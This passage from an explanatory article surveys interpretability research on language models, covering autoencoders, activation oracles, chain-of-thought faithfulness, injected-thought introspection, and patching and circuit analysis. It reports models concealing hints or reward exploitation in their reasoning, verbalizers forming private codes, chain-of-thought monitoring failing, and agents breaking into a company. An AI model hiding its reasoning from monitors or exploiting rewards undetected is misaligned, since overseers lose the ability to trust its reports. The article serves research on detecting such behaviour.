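Denamganaï then measured how much further from the true hidden state the reconstruction moved, as an angle, after each kind of change:

| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78 degrees |
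| Description of a different conversation | 23.86 degrees |

A reworded but true description thus did about thirty times as much damage as a false one in nearly the original words. The reconstruction already misses the true state by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so the total error barely grows. Similarly, someone 22 metres from a lamp-post who steps 1.6 metres sideways ends up only 6 centimetres further away.

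This experiment's weak point is its assumption that the original descriptions were true. If Dingeto's error rate is close to right, many comparisons were between two false claims, and no reconstructor could have picked the true one. That could explain part of the poor result, but not the angles, which show that the score responds little to any single word.

Reconstruction is therefore good evidence that a description belongs to this hidden state rather than another, but weak evidence that any particular sentence in the description is true.

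### When a false word becomes a signal

A false claim can also improve the reconstruction. The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they might develop a private code in which "mirror" stands for a compass. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Denamganaï likewise found that rewording by an outside model usually had little effect on the reconstruction, though about one rewrite in twenty made it much worse.

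Dingeto found such codes in a setting where the truth was known exactly. Small models learned to continue simple stories generated from a template, with slots for details such as a name, a place and an object. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her "at the market carrying a mirror", yet the reconstruction scored 0.94. Replacing "mirror" with another word made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was using the false word. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output, most of the dependence on false words disappeared, but the dependence on true words remained.

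Paraphrasing might not expose a code like this, because a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is still false in the same way. An outside reconstructor is the better check. But the models were small and the stories had tiny vocabularies, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens in an autoencoder for a large model.

### Train the model instead

Dingeto first tried two repairs that seem natural. One trained the model under study to make its hidden states resemble their reconstructions, but this erased information that probes had been able to read. The other rewarded the verbalizer for claims the reconstruction depends on. The verbalizer learned to improve this measure by rearranging its sentences, but its claims were no better supported.

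The remedy that worked leaves the verbalizer alone and changes the model under study. Dingeto calls it RECAP, for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. Researchers choose some content in advance, such as whether each of 64 words occurred recently, and attach simple linear classifiers that try to read it from the hidden state. The model then trains on a combined loss:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

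The weight w sets the emphasis on keeping the chosen content readable. In the template stories, new verbalizers trained on these models output the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared.

On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the gains were smaller. The verbalizer's statements about the chosen words were true about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a model without the extra training. New probes did much better than the verbalizer. Dingeto tested them against someone who falsifies a description by choosing the false word that hurts the reconstruction least, which avoids about 87 per cent of the loss in score that a random false word would cause. A probe on the RECAP model still distinguished the true words from the false ones with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on the ordinary model, where 0.5 is guessing.

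This improves checking but gives up much of the autoencoder's appeal. Someone has to list the content beforehand, as with any probe, and words outside the list gained no protection. The developer also has to keep the classifiers in place during further training, because most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps without them. Changing the chosen content in the hidden state barely altered the model's behaviour, so RECAP can expose information that the model hardly uses.

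In November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried a less drastic repair in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. After training an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B in the ordinary way, they added a short final phase in which a judge model read the text and rewarded true claims. The descriptions became more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague, with phrases like "likely university setting". The judge could check only claims about the text and how it might continue. It was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so the repair doesn't address those claims, which matter most.

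In another of their experiments, Qwen3-8B was better at guessing an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its hidden states than from the essay itself, with nearly every wording of the question. The descriptions had brought out information missing from the model's direct answers. But longer training made descriptions less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem, or to reveal when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer was probably replacing these clues with others that were more useful for rebuilding the state.

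### Activation oracles

Another way to get sentences from a hidden state is to train a language model to answer questions about it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) does this with models that take one or more hidden states and a question in ordinary English. The training questions have known answers. Some are about instructions the researchers had given the model that produced the hidden states, such as what tone to adopt, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The researchers also trained the oracles to predict the words just before or after the position a hidden state came from, which provides unlimited examples without anyone writing questions.

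The oracles could answer some questions unlike these. In one test, the researchers used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading the models' insides. In another, they taught models facts about invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open models recovered facts such as a favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training. These scores are low, but the answers weren't in the text. When they are, an oracle can succeed just by working out roughly what the text said.

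Training an oracle on known answers checks it directly against the truth, which an autoencoder's training does not do, but this works only for questions researchers can already answer. An autoencoder can train on any text and may mention something nobody thought to ask about, so Anthropic has used this method to look for unexpected behaviour in Opus 4.6 and in a deliberately misaligned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a question gives the oracle a cue. If asked whether the model takes the user for a Russian, the oracle can build a plausible answer around the question, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence. They also trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10 per cent.

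Oracles confabulate too, and Karvonen and colleagues note that theirs usually answer even when they have little evidence. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem with better training questions, which ask about reasoning the model has not yet written down. They also tried asking each question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. This rule accepted answers to only 19.4 per cent of the questions, but 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. Over a thousand questions, it would cut wrong answers from 534 to about 11, but also cut right answers from 466 to about 183.

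## Ask the system to explain itself

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's hidden state. Asking the model itself is much less work, since it already writes in ordinary language. Its account is a third source of evidence, beside its behaviour and hidden states. The account may be the reasoning it writes before an answer (its chain of thought), an explanation it gives afterwards, or a report on what is going on inside it. Researchers often take chains of thought at face value. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build on chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model.

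A model can write sensible reasoning but reach its answer another way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws this as a diagram with a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters to the answer passes along P → C → A. Unfaithful reasoning also has a shortcut, P → A, so the chain may leave out what decided the answer. The text alone doesn't show whether the model used the shortcut, so researchers have set up cases where they already know one thing that influenced the answer.

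### Plant a hint

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and gets, say, answer B. She then asks it again, adding a remark that an expert favours C. If the model now answers C, the remark very probably changed its answer, and she checks whether the chain of thought mentions the remark. The score is the share of changed answers where the chain of thought mentions it.

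Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that suggested answers and patterns in the order of the options swayed models on difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations mentioned neither. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

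Young ran the test on 12 open models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The share of changed answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. So the low figures of 2025 do not hold for every model that reasons in writing. The scores also depend somewhat on how the answers are classified. When Young earlier applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

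A keyword count also found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in what they tell the user. The gap alone doesn't show that, because a final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the working. Still, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

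*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole method. It argues that a chain that fails to mention a hint is not necessarily unfaithful, unless one assumes that a model's computation can be neatly described as a series of steps. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", since any readable account of billions of multiplications has to leave nearly all of them out. But for somebody who reads the chain to find out whether the model copied from a leaked answer key, an omission is as bad as a false statement.

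### The sum and the school method

An explanation can also be false. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of a model's internal steps, to trace how Claude adds two numbers. Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one, but the graphs showed a different calculation.

A network could add 47 and 38 without carrying. One part could narrow the sum to between 80 and 89 while another computes that it ends in 5, and only 85 fits both.

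Claude's account was behaviourally faithful, because the school method gives the same sums, but it was not explanatorily faithful. A language model learns from text that contains many explanations of how people add but no description of what that model's own neurons do. When asked how it added, the model can therefore describe how people add without trying to hide anything.

### Compare the explanation with the hidden state

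Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) made this sort of comparison over many two-step questions in *NeuroFaith*. For example, to give the country of the director of *Persona*, a model has to get from the film to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden. The model answered each question, then explained its answer. A second model picked out the middle step named in the explanation. The researchers then looked for that name in the first model's hidden states, using a tool that gets a language model to describe a hidden state in words. They counted the explanation as faithful if the name turned up in at least one of the places where earlier work had found such middle steps.

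When the answer was right, between 48 and 69 per cent of the explanations passed, depending on the model. The largest model, Gemma-2-27B, had the highest pass rate, though it answered only 22.3 per cent of the questions correctly. Its explanations of those correct answers named the right middle step 77.8 per cent of the time, but the researchers found that step in the hidden states only 64.9 per cent of the time. The model may sometimes have gone straight from *Persona* to Sweden, the shortcut from P to A, and produced Bergman only when asked to explain itself. Or Bergman may have been in the hidden states and the tool missed him. The test can also pass an explanation wrongly because, as with probes, a name that appears in a readout may play no part in the answer. The range of 48 to 69 per cent is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

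In a second task, Bhan and colleagues tested whether the model used the concepts it cited when sorting news articles and legal texts into categories. They subtracted each concept's direction from the hidden state and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer changed. By this stricter standard, faithfulness for correct answers ranged from 53 to 96 per cent, and larger models did not consistently do better.

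*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) applied the idea to whole chains of thought from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method picks a few informative tokens in each sentence of the chain and traces which internal features contributed to them. From these traces it builds a graph of how the sentences relate inside the model. It then builds a second graph from the hidden states of the sentences as written and measures how much the two graphs differ. A large difference counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

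On four sets of chains that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, the program matched the labels 69 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 74 per cent for a judge model that read only the text. The internal evidence therefore seems to add something. But the people who wrote the labels couldn't see the true process either, so they relied on observable signs, such as reasoning that appears to justify an answer the model had already settled on. An unfaithful chain that fooled them would be labelled faithful, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to accept it.

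### Reasoning the model cannot do without

The hint tests prove only so much because they all give the model an answer, so it doesn't need to reason. The results may differ when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing anything down.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, bases its case for reading chains of thought largely on a limit in how transformers work. A transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token, so it can do only so many steps in a row. Late layers can't send their results back to early ones, so to keep working with a result, the model has to write it out as a token and read it back in. A long enough calculation must therefore pass through the text. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it has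 to write down an intermediate result that it will need many steps later. The paper adds that models learn from human writing and so tend to write their reasoning in ways people can follow.

On this view a chain of thought is mainly working memory. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends treating it as a scratchpad rather than a narrative about the model's reasoning. Its value depends on whether it contains enough for a developer to notice trouble. People rely on it for that, as investigators did after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

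If the argument is right, written steps should constrain the answer more as tasks get harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this mostly on the open model Gemma-2-9B. They took questions the model had answered correctly in several steps, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school mathematics problems, where the model is usually right, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9 per cent of cases. On general-knowledge questions the figure was 22.3 per cent, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks it was 40.9 per cent.

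Those three figures are not quite comparable, because the planted errors were wrong numbers in the school problems and misleading statements in the other two sets. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Misleading statements carried through in 6.5 per cent of cases on the school problems, and wrong numbers in 64.5 per cent on a hard arithmetic task. They conclude that task difficulty matters far more than the type of error. This seems overstated, since misleading statements had carried through in at most about 24 per cent of cases on the same arithmetic task. But both types of error carry through more often on harder tasks, as the argument predicts.

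The experiment shows that the written steps affect the answer, but not that they report everything that affects it. In the one tested model that had learned to reason from a larger reasoning model, fewer planted errors carried through to the answer, and difficulty made less difference. This may be a good sign, since a model that notices a planted error and corrects it is evidently using its written steps. But it makes the test harder to interpret for the kind of model that developers most want to monitor.

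Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. A chain of thought may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest stays in the hidden states. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Training that rewards chains for looking good could teach models to hide things, and new designs might reason at length without words. Some of these concerns already look justified. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates monitoring failures in four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

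### Inject a thought and ask about it

A chain of thought is about the problem a model is working on. A researcher can also ask the model about itself, for example whether anything unusual is going on inside it. But a model that has learned from people's many accounts of their inner lives can produce a convincing report whether or not it has examined its own workings. Some researchers think that even human introspection is an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

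In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way to check such reports by putting a known concept into the model's hidden state (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). He found the direction for a concept such as "bread" by subtracting an average hidden state, as the researchers behind the Jacobian lens did in their report experiment. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked if it detected one, and added this direction to its hidden state throughout its reply.

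A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named it correctly, all before the word had otherwise appeared in the output. The last condition excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own odd output. In one such failure, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then reversed its answer.

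Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so the result doesn't just reflect a general tendency to agree. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

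Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report on its own state has to be accurate. The report has to depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state has to influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model has to represent the fact that it has a certain thought, not merely turn the thought into words.

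The swap of soccer for rugby in the Jacobian lens research shows why the last condition matters. The model's report was accurate and depended on the state, but the swap might have just made "rugby" the most likely next word, without the model recognising anything. The question "do you detect an injected thought?" is harder to answer that way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes an argument that the direction for a concept has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected. This is indirect evidence, and Lindsey concedes that he has not found the representation itself.

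In another experiment he inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the direction for "bread" into the hidden states before that point, the model said it had meant to write the word. It was apparently consulting its earlier states, as one would hope from introspection, but its account of where the word came from was false because he had altered those states.

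### Notice a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald measured detection and naming separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, at many layers and injection strengths. The detection and naming rates below are for the best layer and exclude incoherent replies.

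| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models, although it was not among the 821 concepts. Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, pleasant, concrete things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had been dimly aware of the concept, their wrong guesses would probably have been close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean".

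A system could detect a change in its hidden state without being able to identify it. Suppose the state is two numbers, usually (1, 1), and that injecting "bread" adds (3, 0) while injecting "ocean" adds (0, 3). The results, (4, 1) and (1, 4), both have a length of about 4.1, compared with 1.4 for the usual state. A part of the network that measures only length would detect either injection but could not distinguish between them. To name the concept, the network also has to use the direction of the change.

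Lederman and Mahowald suggest that when a model names the right concept, the injection itself may have produced the word. Adding the direction for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that has already said yes and must now name a concept may say "bread" for that reason. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and its right ones often came much later, as if the injection needed time to overcome "apple". They also replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept word. At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer.

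The yes answers also need caution. The false-alarm rates come from only 30 and 50 trials, so the true rates could be as high as about 10 and 6 per cent. More seriously, an injection can make Qwen agree to absurd claims. At one of the better layers, at high strength, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At the better layers it always said yes more often to the real question than to these controls, so it probably does detect some injections after allowing for the bias towards yes, but fewer than 53.9 per cent.

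*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports evidence that models can identify the content better than this. Its researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then had a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters choose among nine concepts. Identifying the injected concept every time would convey log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits of information. The model's choices conveyed between 0.52 and 1.66 bits, roughly a sixth to a half of that, so some trace of the concept had survived and influenced them. But the trace may have done so without the model recognising it as an injected thought. The researchers accept that such a trace, together with a signal that something was unusual but not what it was, could explain all their results.

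## Test a reading by changing the hidden state

Suppose a probe on layer 10 of a chatbot gives a high reading for requests the model goes on to refuse and a low reading for the rest. The model's state at layer 10 may cause the refusal. Alternatively, an earlier layer may have detected that the request is about weapons, and that information may affect both layer 10 and, by a separate route, the refusal. The probe would work equally well in either case. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their main example of why a correlation can't show which explanation is right.

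To test the reading, a researcher changes the hidden state at layer 10 while the model runs and checks whether the model still refuses. Several earlier experiments worked this way, including the swap of soccer for rugby and the injected thoughts. Interventions can also mislead, sometimes in ways that are harder to notice than a false correlation.

### Ablation, patching and steering

In ablation, a researcher removes a component, such as a neuron, an attention head (one of several units that work side by side in an attention step) or a whole layer. She sets its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the model then fails at a task, it needed the component for that task, at least on the inputs tested. But it may need the same component for many other tasks. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore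 scores a set of heads by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task being studied.

Patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers Paris instead of Rome, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. Patching is more specific than ablation because it changes only what differs between the two inputs.

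It also matters which run receives the copy. Let Y be the score for the right answer, a the original prompt, a′ an altered prompt with a different answer, and M the component:

noising effect = Y(a) - Y(a, with M from a′)

denoising effect = Y(a′, with M from a) - Y(a′)

Noising spoils one component in a good run, to test whether the behaviour needs it. Denoising restores one component in a spoiled run, to test whether that is enough to bring the behaviour back. The two tests can give very different results. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, spoiling one has no effect, but restoring one repairs the answer. If the model needs both, spoiling one ruins the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

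Steering adds a direction to the hidden state, as in the change from rabbit to mouse. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a common recipe for making a model more truthful. The researcher records hidden states for truthful and false answers to the same questions, subtracts the average false state from the average truthful one to get a direction v, and adds it at every token the model writes:

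h′ = h + αv

If answers become more truthful as α increases, she can control truthfulness to some extent. This doesn't show that the model itself represents truthfulness along v. For instance, the truthful answers in her examples may also have been more cautious, in which case v would contain caution too.

### Interventions on networks A and B

A reader can work out each kind of result by hand in the two small networks that compute XOR. In network A, h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 is the amount by which that count exceeds one, and the output is h1 - 2h2. Network B compares the two inputs, and its output is h1 + h2.

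| Network and input | Change | State before and after | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, (1, 0) | Set h1 to 0 | (1, 0) → (0, 0) | 1 → 0 |
| B, (1, 0) | Swap h1 and h2 | (1, 0) → (0, 1) | 1 → 1 |
| A, (1, 0) | Set h2 to 0 | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | 1 → 1 |
| A, (1, 1) | Set h2 to 0 | (2, 1) → (2, 0) | 0 → 2 |
| A, (1, 0) | Copy h2 from the run on (1, 1) | (1, 0) → (1, 1) | 1 → -1 |

The earlier probe showed that network B's hidden state contains information about which input is on. The network doesn't use this information to compute its output, so swapping the units leaves the output at 1. Setting h1 to 0 does change the output, and someone who tried only ablation could conclude that the network uses the information. But the ablation also destroyed the size of the difference, which the network does use, so it could not show whether the output depended on that size or on which input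 was on.

In network A, h2 is already 0 on the input (1, 0), so a researcher who ablated it only on that input would think it useless. On (1, 1), the same ablation raises the output from 0 to 2.

The last row is misleading. On the four test inputs, h2 is 1 only when both inputs are on, and the right answer is then 0. A researcher could reasonably read h2 as a signal for "both on" and expect that copying that value into the run on (1, 0) would make the output 0. The output is -1, which seems to refute her reading, although the reading is correct for all four inputs. She gets -1 because copying h2 alone creates the hidden state (1, 1), a count of one with an excess of one, which none of the four inputs produces. If she copies both units, the hidden state is (2, 1) and the output is 0, as she expected.

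Ablating h2 on (1, 1) also creates a state that none of the inputs produces, (2, 0), yet it leads to the right conclusion, that h2 cancels a count of two. A result from an unnatural state can therefore be useful, but it describes how the network responds to a state it never reaches in normal use, which may or may not resemble its normal behaviour.

### Changing a 3 into an 8

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used interventions to test a detailed reading of how language models represent order. If a hidden state were only a sum of directions for the words in a sentence, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same state. McCoy and colleagues propose that the model instead combines each item (the filler) with its position (the role). In their method, which they call DISCOVER, every filler and every role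 has its own list of numbers. Multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other gives a table for the pair, written f ⊗ r. The predicted hidden state is then

h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where the sum runs over all the pairs. Training adjusts the lists, the matrix W and the constants b until the predictions match the model's real hidden states.

They mainly studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They first replaced the hidden states for the whole input, in every layer, with the ones from the formula. With the best choice of roles, accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task. The formula therefore keeps nearly everything the model needs for these tasks, but this doesn't show that the model treats the parts of the sum as separate.

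To test that, they changed one part at a time. Given -2 + 3 × -4, the model answers -14. They subtracted the formula's term for a 3 in that position and added its term for an 8:

h′ = h - W(f₃ ⊗ r) + W(f₈ ⊗ r)

The answer should then be -2 + 8 × -4 = -34, and the model gave -34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the expected answer in 90.3 per cent of cases on average.

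The arithmetic edit is less remarkable than it looks, because McCoy and colleagues changed the hidden states in every layer and at every token where their analysis implied that the 3 had left a trace. That is not very different from giving the model an 8 to begin with. The edit is interesting mainly because they calculated the change from a formula instead of copying it from a run that contained an 8, as patching would have done.

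Edits to the structure are better evidence. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers kept the word "polite" but changed its role, and the model behaved as if the economists were polite. Moving an adjective worked 98 per cent of the time, and moving a longer phrase, such as "near the gardener", worked 89.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited only the states at the tokens they were changing, replacing an item still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less often. This suggests that information about how the words are arranged is spread across the sentence. In two grammar tasks, edits that followed the grammatical structure also did much better than edits that followed only word order.

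The researchers had to supply the possible roles themselves, and a formula that works may include distinctions the model doesn't make. For example, if a network tracks each letter's place from the left, roles that record its place from both ends will fit just as well. The researchers also don't claim to explain how the model computes these states.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

Explaining how a model gets from one state to the next requires identifying a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation. In a well-studied example, GPT-2 Small is given a text that says Mary and John went to a shop and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model adds "Mary". Makelov and colleagues summarise the earlier analysis of this circuit. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads,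 called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the end.

Finding such a circuit one component at a time is slow. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), introduced a method that produces a diagram, called an attribution graph, of the computation for a single prompt. The method starts with a replacement model, in which a second network substitutes for the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, this network uses many features, most of them inactive at any one time, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' output rather than its own input.

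For the chosen prompt, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling at their values from the original run. As rakaar points out in *Paper of the Day*, the effect of one feature on another is linear when these are fixed. A researcher can then calculate how much each active feature adds to every later one and to the score of each possible next token.

The replacement is only approximate, so the graph needs error nodes for what the features miss. In network A, the input (1, 1) gives an output of 0, with 2 from h1 and -2 from h2. If the replacement for h1 gave 1.8, the graph would show 1.8 from that feature, 0.2 from an error node and -2 from h2. The total is still right, but nobody knows what the 0.2 represents. If much of an answer passes through error nodes, the graph explains little of it.

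An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its account of the original model is a hypothesis. The usual check is to set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making these graphs, describes this method. Attribution graphs have shown how Claude adds numbers. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights another finding from them, that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

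These examples are successes that the researchers chose to publish. *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary by Knowledge Atlas, reports that the method gives satisfying insight for only about 25 per cent of prompts, and that features that work by preventing an output are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also says that the graphs only partly reveal the model's steps. The method is therefore useful for exploring a model, but it can't guarantee an explanation of any particular answer.

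The original method also can't explain why a head attends to one word and not another, because it freezes the attention patterns. In the circuit for Mary and John, that is most of what needs explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features.

### Backup components

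Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged even when that component normally produces it, because a backup can take over. Suppose that a main unit p has the value 1, a backup unit computes b = relu(1 - p), and the output is p + b. Normally b is 0, so the output is 1 and comes entirely from p. If a researcher ablates p by setting it to 0, b rises to 1 and the output is still 1, so she measures an effect of 0.

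GPT-2 Small similarly has backup heads that become more active when researchers remove its main heads, the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues spoiled each group and measured how far the model's score for the right name, minus its score for the wrong one, fell. It fell by 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, so the backups looked more important. When they also held later components at their values from the normal run, so that these could not compensate, the drop was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

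They compare this to a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

Both measurements are valid. Holding the backups fixed shows which heads supply the answer in a normal run, but anyone who plans to switch off a behaviour by removing heads needs the first measurement, because the backups will respond. Holding them fixed may also put the model in another state that it never reaches by itself, with a main head missing and its backup inactive.

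Researchers usually don't know in advance which components are backups, and they can't test every combination. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote a program that samples sets, starting with large ones, and gradually learns which have the largest effects. On five tasks in three models, removing the circuits it found damaged the chosen task more, relative to the damage elsewhere, than removing circuits found by faster approximate methods. Its circuits did at least as well as those found by testing every head separately.

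### A direction that creates the effect

A false positive is also possible. Patching can appear to locate information in a place that the model doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues found this when patching a single direction instead of a whole component. To copy only the part of a state that lies along a direction v of length 1, a researcher calculates

h′ = h + (v · h_source - v · h)v

The paper's simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and an output equal to 2h2 + h3. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit, because the first unit contains x but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always 0.

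Suppose the researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third unit. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). The amounts along the direction differ by about 2.83, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the new state is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The patch produces this output by moving information from the first unit, which is unconnected, into the second, which is normally 0. This creates a path the network never uses, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude, as she would from the output, that the network carries its input along this direction.

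They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In the task with Mary and John, they looked for a direction that represents which name came first. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 per cent means that no preference is left. Copying the entire state of the MLP in layer 8 had an effect of -8 per cent, which means that it slightly increased the preference. Yet copying along just one trained direction in the same MLP had an effect of 46.7 per cent, which is already suspicious because copying the entire state also copies that direction.

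They then split the direction into the part that can affect the MLP's output and the part that can't. The second part, by definition, had no effect alone. Removing it should have made little difference if the direction were real, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction they trained in the residual stream passed a similar check, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. So patching along a direction can work, but a large effect alone does not show that it has.

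Many such illusions are possible because at least three-quarters of the dimensions in that MLP's hidden state have no effect on its output, and a training procedure that searches for any direction with a large effect can use them. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the network with three units the distinction is partly artificial, because a different choice of coordinates would make the illusory direction look like the normal one. In GPT-2, such a change would require mixing numbers from separate components, so they have better grounds for calling the result an illusion.

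### Where to edit a fact

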